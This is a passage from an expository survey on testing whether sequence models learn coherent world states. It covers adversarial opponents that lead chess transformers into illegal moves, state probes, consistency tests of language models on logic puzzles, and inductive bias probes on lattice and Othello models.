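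- The *illegal-move oracle* tries each legal move and looks at the model's predictions for the reply. The score is the probability of the most likely illegal reply.
- The *board-state oracle* uses a state probe. The score is the probe's error after the move, measured against the true board.
- The *adversarial detour*, taken from the taxi study, plays the legal move that the model considers least likely.
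- The *random* opponent ignores the model and picks any legal move.
- The *model's own move* is the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability. This is a friendly opponent that lets the model play both sides and corrects White's illegal moves.

The invented position below shows how they differ. White has four legal moves.

| White's move | Model's probability for this move | Most likely illegal reply | Probe's error |
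|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn advance | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Bishop check | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Knight retreat | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Queen sacrifice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The illegal-move oracle plays the bishop check and makes the model err immediately, because an illegal reply with a probability of 0.55 must be the model's top choice. The board-state oracle retreats the knight, the adversarial detour sacrifices the queen, and the model's own move is the pawn advance, but none of these three moves leads directly to an error here.

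The illegal-move oracle is slower than the adversarial detour because it looks ahead. Against one of the models, the oracle took about 29 seconds per game on a single high-end chip, compared with 1.5 seconds for the detour.

Playing against the model also tests only part of soundness. The definition covers every legal prefix, but after the opening, the opponent can only reach positions that follow from the model's own replies. For example, the alternator from the two-column game makes an illegal move after AAB. If it plays second, however, it answers every A with B and every B with A, so the columns stay level and it never errs. An opponent's success rate is therefore a lower bound on how easily a tester could find an illegal move if they could choose any legal prefix.

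### The 24 models

Balogh and Jelasity trained models on six sets of games. Three sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games in which the chess program Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. They removed all games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

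On each set they trained four transformers with the GPT-2 design and 86 million parameters, using a different objective for each. The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second, the *probability-distribution objective*, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal next tokens, using the kind of labels that Bhattamishra and colleagues study. The other two each add a linear probe to one of the first two and train it together with the network, in the hope that the network will keep better track of the board.

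The model always played its most probable token. Since most of the opponents were deterministic too, each starting position would give only one game against them. To get a sample of games, Balogh and Jelasity took 1,000 different ten-move openings from each model's training games and started one game from each opening.

### High accuracy and lost games

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the three largest sets chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The model trained on 10 million random games with next-token prediction scored 99.86%. If its errors were independent, about 7% of games with 50 replies would contain an illegal one. But the illegal-move oracle got this model to choose an illegal move in 97.2% of games.

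The other opponents did much worse against it. Random play won 67.3% of games, the board-state oracle 54.1%, the adversarial detour 51.6% and the model's own move 17.2%. The adversarial detour found errors in about half as many games as a direct search and did no better than random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the moves to which a model assigns the lowest probability are essentially random relative to the model. A model that handles detours in the taxi experiments may therefore still fail when an opponent searches directly for its errors.

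The 97.2% includes the 44.5% of games in which the model made an illegal move and the 50.2% in which it wrongly predicted that the game was over. Ending a game early counts as a violation because every random training game ended by the rules. But reading the 97.2% as the rate of illegal piece moves would overstate that rate by about a factor of two.

For models trained on human games, the second kind of failure, a false ending, is harder to judge. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. Against the Lichess model trained with next-token prediction, an adversary that played the model's own move won 28.7% of games, with 21.2% due to a false ending and only 3.0% to an illegal move. A model that stops in a hopeless position is following the pattern in its training data, but the test counts this as an error.

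Balogh and Jelasity also tried a variant of the illegal-move oracle that adds up the probabilities of illegal replies instead of using only the largest. The next table shows the results for the six models with next-token prediction.

| Training games | Legal moves on ordinary test games | Games won by random play | Games won by the summing oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
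| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

The models trained on 10 million random games and on the Lichess games score practically the same on the ordinary test, but the oracle beats one of them about twice as often as the other. More data of the same kind makes a model harder to beat, at least for random play. However, all the models made three passes over their data, so models with more data also trained longer, and the comparison does not separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

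The weakness also appears in models other than GPT-2. In an appendix, Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 models of the more recent LLaMA design. Against the models trained with next-token prediction, the illegal-move oracle won 97.9% of games when the training data was 10 million random games and 65.9% when it was Lichess games.

### The Lichess model in unfamiliar positions

The Lichess result seems to contradict the taxi study, where random training data gave the more coherent model. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model benefits from concentrating its probability on a few good moves, which tend to lead back to positions like those in its training data. To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves.

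| Opponent | Familiar opening, 10 moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random play | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's own move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial detour | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Board-state oracle | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The oracle won 86.4% of games from the least familiar positions, more than twice its rate from familiar ones. Even the random opponent won nearly half its games from the least familiar positions. This is strong evidence that the model's good results depend on the kind of position it starts from, which would not happen if it had learned the rules in general form.

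The random openings are longer as well as stranger, so part of the rise could come from starting later in the game. A control with 60-move openings taken from real Lichess games would show how much. The success rate of the model's own move also fell at first, from 28.7% to 20.3%. Most of its wins from familiar openings were false endings, which may be less common after random play.

### Collapse past the training length

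Many of the models suddenly become unreliable at move 150, the length of the longest training games, even though the rules of chess don't change there. The effect is strongest for models trained on large datasets with the probability-distribution objective. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these models don't use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of game length.

The collapse also inflates some of the success rates, which can make a training objective look worse than it is. Random play won 91.4% of games against the Lichess model trained with the probability-distribution objective, compared with 10.7% against the one trained with next-token prediction. Illegal moves account for only 15.1 of those 91.4 points, and false endings for 1.6. These games lasted 132 moves on average after the ten-move opening. Most of the wins therefore probably came when the model ran past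 move 150, after playing legally for as long as any game in its training data.

The collapse could also come from how GPT-2 encodes sequence position, rather than from how it tracks the board. GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each position in a sequence, and it can't learn useful ones for positions that never occur in training. A network could therefore track the board perfectly up to move 150 and still fail afterwards. LLaMA instead rotates its internal vectors by an angle that depends on the position. The LLaMA models also show a bias towards 150 moves, but some of them predict legal moves beyond it, and Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the position encoding is the reason. The collapse disproves soundness either way, since the definition has no length limit, but it's weak evidence about whether the network represents the board.

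### Whether the probed board drives the moves

State probes read the board from these networks with high accuracy, but high probe accuracy does not guarantee that a network can withstand an opponent. For the model trained on 10 million random games with next-token prediction, a probe trained afterwards labelled 95.5% of squares correctly. Many squares are empty, which makes the task easier, and accuracy drops to 88.1% without the empty squares that the probe labelled correctly. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the probe together with the network, its accuracy rounded to 100%, but the illegal-move oracle beat that network in 97.6% of games.

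Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board state the probe decodes has hardly any effect on which move the model chooses. They offer three pieces of evidence besides the failure of joint training.

The first compares gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the network's activations would most increase an error. The researchers computed one gradient for the next-token error and another for the probe's error, both at the last layer. If the two tasks relied on the same features, these directions should overlap. The researchers measured the *cosine distance* between them, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones, and found averages between 0.966 and 1.000 across the 24 models.

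Two unrelated tasks would be expected to give perpendicular directions, but the last layer could also show no overlap when the board is essential to choosing a move. The network may use the board in its middle layers to work out the move, leaving mostly the result by the last layer. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional space of these activations would also be nearly perpendicular.

The weakness of the board-state oracle is the second piece of evidence. The oracle does confuse the probe, which makes many more errors in the oracle's games than in ordinary ones. But the oracle succeeds less often than random play at making the model play an illegal move (54.1% against 67.3% for the model trained on 10 million random games). If the model chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, confusing the probe should be an effective way to cause illegal moves.

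Balogh and Jelasity took the illegal moves from the board-state oracle's games and checked whether each would have been legal on the mistaken board that the probe decoded. For the same model, only 14.4% would have been. (One passage in the paper describes the figure the other way round, but only this reading fits its conclusion.) A player who follows the rules on a mistaken board should make moves that are legal on that board, so mistaken boards of this kind can explain few of the errors.

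The model may still use the board. A player can know where every piece stands and still break a rule, for instance by moving a piece that shields the king from attack. That move is illegal on both the true board and the probe's board, so it counts towards the other 85.6% even if the player used the board to choose it. Trying to move a piece that could not legally move and breaking more complicated rules, such as those on castling, are errors of this type, and both were among the most frequent across all models. Only moves from an empty square or with an opponent's piece clearly show that a model has the position wrong.

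All this evidence comes from linear probes on the last layer. A nonlinear probe, or one placed earlier in the network, might find a representation of the board that the model does use. A more direct test is to change the representation and see whether the moves change with it. Li and colleagues did this for Othello in earlier layers and found that the predictions changed to match the altered board. The random-walk taxi model also used its internal map.

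## Testing language models on logic puzzles through prompts

The taxi, Othello and chess models each learned a single world, and researchers could read the probability they gave to every token. General-purpose language models are harder to test. The companies that run them often hide token probabilities, and the models may reason in words before they answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning the model might have written first, which is infeasible to compute. Vafa and colleagues therefore replaced the acceptance threshold with a question. The tester gives the model some statements about a situation, adds one more, asks whether the new statement is possible given the others, and counts a yes as acceptance.

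### Three people and three seats

People A, B and C sit in a row of three seats, so there are six possible arrangements: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Each statement about the seating counts as a token. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is legal if it fits at least one arrangement in that set.

Two kinds of statement, "A is in seat 1" and "B is two seats away from C", are enough to illustrate this. There are twelve such statements, nine that put a person in a seat and three that put two people two seats apart.

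| Statements so far | Arrangements still possible | Possible further statements (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| none | all six | 12 |
| A in seat 1 | ABC, ACB | 7 |
| A in seat 2 | BAC, CAB | 6 |
| B two seats away from C | BAC, CAB | 6 |
| A in seat 1, B in seat 2 | ABC | 4 |
| A in seat 1, C in seat 3 | ABC | 4 |

The last two prefixes leave the same single arrangement, so a model should judge the same further statements possible after each. Its judgments should also match after "A in seat 2" and "B two seats away from C", because B and C can only be two seats apart if A sits between them.

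With these twelve statements, the puzzle has sixteen states besides the reject state. For any two of them, at least one statement is possible in one and impossible in the other. Unlike cumulative Connect-4, the puzzle therefore has no two states that differ only in which longer sequences they allow, and low scores here come from wrong answers to single yes-or-no questions.

### The 2024 results

For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues fixed a state by drawing at most two random statements. They built two prefixes for it by adding random statements consistent with the state until only its arrangements remained possible. For each pair of prefixes, they drew five further statements, half the time from the possible ones and half the time from all statements. The model judged each statement after both prefixes, and the pair failed if the two judgments differed for any statement.

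To measure distinction recall, they took two different states and drew five statements from the true boundary, which is small enough here to compute in full. They did not measure distinction precision because sampling the model's own boundary would have taken too many queries. The models reasoned step by step and always wrote their most probable next token (greedy decoding). The scores are averages over 100 samples, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05. "Task accuracy" is the share of puzzles a model solved when the statements fixed everyone's seat.

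| Model | Task accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but failed about four in five compression pairs. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scores above 40% on compression, and in the appendix that none exceeds 0.35. Both statements conflict with their table, which lists 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. The highest score among the other models is 0.35, so the text may predate that model's inclusion. The broader conclusion still holds, because even 0.53 is far from 1.

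All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but they still show how to read such scores. A compression score of 0.21 over five statements corresponds to about 73% agreement on single statements, if each statement is equally likely to cause a failure (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). A model that made independent errors on 16% of its answers would have about the same rate of agreement. Answering by coin toss would give 50% agreement and a score of 0.03.

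The coin also provides a baseline for recall. It scores 0.25 because it accepts a statement after the first prefix and rejects it after the second a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5's recall was only 0.18, although its compression score was higher than GPT-4's. Like the uniform guesser, GPT-3.5 seems to have often given the same answer regardless of the state.

Other tests show the same pattern more starkly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a set of statements can all be true together, which is close to the question in the seating puzzle. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters said yes to nearly everything, so it answered correctly for 100% of one type of consistent set with ten statements but for only 1.7% of contradictory sets of that size. When asked for an assignment that made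 the consistent statements true, it gave a correct one 1.7% of the time. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) proves more generally that a model with no ability to reason can be perfectly coherent if it gives a statement and its negation the same probability, at most one half.

### What a failed pair can mean

A model can fail a compression pair because it has lost track of which arrangements are still possible. It can also fail after it has tracked them correctly, either by answering one question wrong or by being sensitive to the wording. The published score does not distinguish between these causes.

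Even in a small puzzle, the same question can be harder after one of two equivalent prefixes than after the other. After "A in seat 1, C in seat 3", the statement "C is in seat 3" repeats what the prompt contains. After "A in seat 1, B in seat 2", the model has to work out that only seat 3 is left for C. A model that sometimes gets that extra step wrong would fail the pair.

A model could also misread the question. After "A in seat 1", the statement "B is in seat 2" is possible but not certain. If a model always treated "possible" as "certain", it would answer no, which would lower its recall, but it could still pass the compression test.

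Extra prompts would help to separate the causes. The first prompt in each comparison below is "A in seat 1, B in seat 2".

| Second prompt | What a changed answer would indicate |
|---|---|
| The same words again | Randomness in the model's answers |
| B in seat 2, A in seat 1 | Sensitivity to order |
| Seat 1 is A's and seat 2 is B's | Sensitivity to wording |
| A in seat 1, C in seat 3 | Any of the above, unequal difficulty, or a failure to merge the descriptions |

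The last rate is evidence about merging only to the extent that it exceeds the others. The first comparison requires random sampling, because greedy decoding should give the same answer each time and hide how close the decision was. A tester should also record which of the two answers was wrong.

Another approach is to ask the model for the state directly, as a list of the arrangements that are still possible. If the list is right but a later yes-or-no answer is wrong, the model erred in answering the question rather than in tracking the state. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) did something similar with chess in *Tracking World States with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 human games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write out the position. A program then drew random four-move sequences that were legal from the written position and checked whether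 they were also legal from the true one. The share that passed fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest, although GPT-4o's next move remained legal almost every time.

In this method, a program judges which moves are legal, so the model's slips on individual questions no longer affect the score. The wording of the prompt still affects it, and Harang and colleagues name this sensitivity as a major limitation. They also note that a model may track a position and still fail to write it down correctly.

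### Equivalent descriptions given to newer models

Nobody appears to have published compression and distinction scores for a language model released in 2025 or 2026. But several studies test whether newer models give the same answer to equivalent descriptions, and some include the missing controls.

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles made of facts, rules and a query. They kept the facts and the query fixed and rewrote the rules in logically equivalent forms, for example turning "if P then Q" into "not P, or Q". OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers. To account for randomness, the researchers also ran each model twice on the original puzzles, and rewriting the rules changed about 20 percentage points more answers than repeating the puzzles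 did. Explaining the equivalence rules in the prompt hardly helped. Accuracy on the rewritten puzzles rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen.

Randomness on the original puzzles therefore can't explain most of the changed answers, but differences in difficulty might. Liu and colleagues argue against this by comparing two rewritten versions, where o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of puzzles and from wrong to right on 10.8%. These similar rates show that neither version was much harder than the other. However, a model that made unrelated errors on two equally hard versions would also produce similar rates. The baseline also covers only the original puzzles, and answers to the harder rewritten ones may vary more from run to run. Repeating the rewritten prompts would show whether they do.

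In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) used a simpler world, a line of people. The model reads one sentence for each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in shuffled order. It must then say whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent prompt rewords some of the sentences (for example, "Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the order again. The test used 200 pairs of prompts at each line length, from 4 to 1,024 people.

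Jiang and Zhai report separately how often both answers are right, both are wrong, or only one is right, so they do not count agreement on a wrong answer as success. On puzzles with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to both prompts in 67.3% of pairs, but both answers were right in only 56.8%.

In the controls, wording affected accuracy far more than sentence order did. Shuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while turning every sentence around lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by another 11.2. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original prompts from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of the left-right prompts, although the correct answer was no for half of them.

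Premise order can matter more on other questions. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions that tend to lead people into fallacies, and found that reversing the premises significantly reduced those fallacies in most of the models.

Reasoning before answering removed most of the inconsistency on the line puzzle. The table shows GPT-5.4's results at four levels of reasoning effort, averaged over lengths up to 1,024.

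| Reasoning effort | Right on original prompts | Right on equivalent prompts | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

At 99.4% agreement per question, a model would pass a five-question compression pair about 97% of the time if its errors were independent. But with 2,048 people and high effort, GPT-5.4 answered 94.0% of original prompts correctly and 65.0% of equivalent ones. Jiang and Zhai used a different method to choose which sentences to turn around at that length, so length alone may not explain the weaker result. The question also has a shortcut, because the person at the front never appears behind anyone. A model can answer it from one sentence about either end, so a high score does not show that the model reconstructed the line.

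More reasoning does not always help. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic questions and four rewritten versions of each. A model passes a group only if it answers the original and all four rewrites correctly.

| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
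| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

High effort left GPT-5.4's total score unchanged, but it raised the score on stacked negations from 50% to 94% of groups and lowered the score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The model answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 "all" and "some" questions, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 wrong.

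To control for wording, they also rephrase the problems lightly, for example in the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the rephrased version right in 98.7% of cases. This fell to 72.4% when the second version was the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". At least on these questions, the model therefore struggled with the logical form. Some of the rewrites change only the question and keep the premises. In terms of the seating puzzle, these vary the continuation but not the prefix, so they do not test whether a model merges two histories.

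The rewrites in these three studies also mostly work sentence by sentence. For example, "Bob is behind Amy" means the same as "Amy is in front of Bob". A model could pass these newer tests by translating each sentence into a standard form, without working out what the sentences jointly allow. To pass the seating test, it would have to combine facts, because "B in seat 2" and "C in seat 3" are different facts that lead to the same state only when A is in seat 1.

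The closest evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 concerns reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 elementary questions, six times each. The questions came in groups of four close variants and were drawn from a pool on which earlier models had failed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, but its chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each was 92.4%. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%.

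About half of the average shortfall across the 18 models came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions it answered correctly on only some runs. A compression test without repeated prompts would count both kinds as incoherence. The variants in a group may have different correct answers, so they do not describe a single state. Most of the errors also concerned images. But among the twelve best models, when a group contained any failure, the model usually answered the other three variants correctly on every run. One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying ability.

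## Testing whether a model carries its states over to new tasks

The tests so far concern which continuations a model accepts or chooses, but people also use trained models as a starting point for other tasks. A taxi company, for example, might adapt a route model to predict how long a taxi will wait for its next passenger. If the model keeps track of the current intersection, what it learns from a few waiting times at one intersection should apply to every route that ends there. Otherwise, it may predict different waits for two routes that end at the same intersection.

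*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this ability called an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extend limited data in some ways and not others. Every learner has one, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. The researchers, three of whom also worked on the taxi study, reason that a model that has learned the true states should tend towards rules that depend only on the state.

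### How the probe works

For a world with finitely many states, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start with a *pretrained* model, which has already learned to predict next tokens.
2. Toss a coin for every state to give it a label, 0 or 1.
3. Draw 100 sequences and label each with the label of the state it leads to.
4. *Fine-tune* a copy of the model on these 100 examples. This continues the training on the new task and changes the network's weights.
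5. Let the adapted copy predict labels for sequences outside its training set.
6. Repeat from step 2 until there are 100 datasets and 100 adapted copies.
7. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs drawn from a sample of 2,000.

Two measures summarise the comparison. R-IB, the bias towards *respecting* state, is

the share of cases in which an adapted copy gives both inputs the same label, when the inputs lead to the same state.

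D-IB, the bias towards *distinguishing* states, is

1 − the share of cases in which an adapted copy gives both inputs the same label, when the inputs lead to different states.

R-IB parallels the compression test, and D-IB parallels the distinction test. But the labels are unrelated to which moves are legal, so the probe measures how the model learns a new task. It also averages over pairs and datasets, whereas a single rejection makes a pair fail the compression test.

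The inductive bias probe requires knowing only whether two inputs share a state. This makes it different from a state probe, whose score can depend on whether the tester describes an Othello disc as black or white or as belonging to the current player.

### Two states and six prefixes

In the two-column game, the prefixes AAB, ABA and BAA lead to the state (2,1), and ABB, BAB and BBA lead to (1,2). Suppose each training set contains AAB and BBA with their labels, and the learner must label the other four prefixes. The two training prefixes can be labeled in four ways. The table shows the predictions of a learner that copies the label of the training prefix leading to the same state, and of one that copies the label of the training prefix with the same first token.

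| Labels of AAB and BBA | By state: ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB | By first token: ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The learner that labels sequences by their state always gives ABA and BAA the same label, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is only 1/2, because the coin gives both states the same label half the time, and no learner that follows the labels can do better. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. (Their appendix reverses this scale, but the results fit only the version given here.) The simplest rescaling with these end points replaces R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1 and doubles D-IB.

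| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By state | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| By first token | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for every input | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why neither score means much alone. A learner that ignores its input gets a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random gets a perfect D-IB.

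The probe also does not measure whether the predicted labels are right. A learner that copies the label of the training prefix with the same *last* token would give ABA and BAA the label of BBA, and ABB and BAB the label of AAB. Whenever those two labels differ, all four predictions are wrong, yet both scores are perfect. Vafa and colleagues leave accuracy out deliberately, because the true states do not determine the labels of states missing from the training set. A shortcut can therefore pass if it happens to group the sampled inputs the same way the states do.

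### States that vary continuously

A planet's position and speed can take any value, so two inputs almost never share a state exactly. For such worlds, the general version of the probe measures how well the model's prediction for one input can be worked out from its prediction for another. For inputs x₁ and x₂, this *extrapolative predictability* is

I(x₁, x₂) = − min over h of the average over datasets D of loss(h(m_D(x₁)), m_D(x₂)).

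Here m_D is the model after adaptation to dataset D, and h is a function from a family the tester chooses. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the prediction unchanged and the loss is the squared difference, so the measure is the negative of the average squared difference between the two predictions.

To know what value to expect, the tester fits an *oracle*, a learner that receives the true state as its input, to the same datasets. Suppose that, across two datasets, the oracle predicts 2.0 and −1.0 for the first input and 2.1 and −1.1 for the second. Its predictability is −0.01, so the two states are almost interchangeable. If the model predicts 2.0 and −1.0 for the first input but 1.0 and 1.0 for the second, its predictability is −2.5, and it has failed to treat similar states alike.

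The tester groups pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and plots the model's average value for each group. If the model extrapolates from the data as the oracle does, the plot is a 45-degree line. If there are two labels and finitely many states, and h is the identity function, the plot reduces to two points, which are R-IB and D-IB up to a change of sign.

### Positions on a line

The simplest world that Vafa and colleagues tested is a *lattice*, a row of two to five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The only illegal moves are those off either end. The training data contain 10 million tokens of random legal moves, in sequences of 100.

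The team compared five network designs: a transformer, two recurrent networks (a plain RNN and an LSTM, which has a separate memory), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). The recurrent and state-space models carry a running summary from one token to the next, whereas a transformer looks back over the whole sequence.

All five designs scored 100% on the next-token test with five positions, but a model that always predicted staying in place would get the same score, because that move is always legal. The probe results for five positions are below, on the rescaled measures. "Untrained" networks start fine-tuning from random weights.

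| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |

Pretraining helped every network treat histories that end at the same position alike. But only the LSTM comes close to a good score on both measures, and the transformer is the weakest on both. A hundred examples will almost always include all five positions, so a model that had learned to count its steps could score close to 1.

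Scores fell as the number of positions increased. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Peter Chang calls the bias towards the true state "pretty good" with two or three positions. The article also links the decline to the number of dimensions, but the experiment varied only the number of positions on a line.

### Othello openings

The Othello models trained on 20 million games. Their most probable move was legal between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time.

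Two random games seldom reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A model could therefore get a high R-IB by tracking only which moves had occurred. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues chose one common board after ten moves and used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves. They tested the models on all 2,100 prefixes of these openings. The control works fully only for complete openings, since shorter prefixes can still contain different moves. It also confines the test to a very small part of the game.

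| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The standard errors are at most 0.034. Pretraining raised R-IB for four of the networks and lowered D-IB for all five. For the transformer, it did not measurably change R-IB and lowered D-IB by 0.22, so by this test, pretraining on 20 million games gave the transformer a worse starting point than random weights. A different transformer trained on random games had scored 0.98 on compression.

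All the models have a lower D-IB on Othello than on the lattice, although the RNN's drop is negligible. R-IB is higher on Othello for every pretrained network except the LSTM, so Vafa and colleagues' statement that all the models do worse on Othello holds only for D-IB.

A low D-IB is also harder to interpret here, because 100 training examples leave some boards unlabelled. A learner could recognise every board but give all unlabelled boards the same default label. If a share c of the test inputs have boards that appear in the training set, this learner merges only pairs in which both boards are unlabelled, so its rescaled D-IB is about 1 − (1 − c)², or 0.51 when c = 0.3. Its R-IB would still be 1, so the models' R-IB scores of 0.56 to 0.70 are better evidence of a real failure.

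The scores also change with the size of the datasets.

| Examples per dataset | Transformer's R-IB | Transformer's D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 |
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 |

The other four networks show the same trend. With ten examples, the adapted models mostly give different boards the same label, and with 500 they mostly separate them. A tester who chose another dataset size would therefore describe the same pretrained network quite differently. Running an oracle on the same Othello datasets would show how much of the change comes from the task and how much from the models. For the transformer, the number of fine-tuning steps mattered much less than the number of examples, and R-IB stayed between 0.703 and 0.775 from 10 to 500 steps.

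### Grouping states by their legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the states that the models merge. Next-token prediction rewards a model for knowing which moves are legal now, so a model might group two boards together if they allow the same next moves. On the five-position lattice, such a model would merge positions 2, 3 and 4, where every move is legal. These positions differ only in which later moves are legal. Moving left twice is legal from position 3, for example, but not from position 2.

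The team split D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states with the same legal next moves and one for pairs whose legal next moves differ.

| Pretrained network | Lattice: same next moves | Lattice: different next moves | Othello: same next moves | Othello: different next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
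| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network is worse at separating states that allow the same next moves than states that don't. Vafa and colleagues call all ten gaps statistically significant. Most of the Othello gaps are several standard errors wide. On the lattice, the gaps for the RNN, LSTM and transformer are less than two standard errors if the errors are independent, but a paired comparison on the same datasets could be more precise.

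This grouping is only a tendency, and the models also use other information. A model that used only the legal next moves would score 0 on the first kind of pair, but the lowest score is 0.458.

Similarity between states could also produce part of the gap. Pairs of lattice positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for other pairs. A model that confused neighbouring positions would show the same pattern. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common. Comparing equally distant pairs with and without the same legal moves would separate the two explanations.

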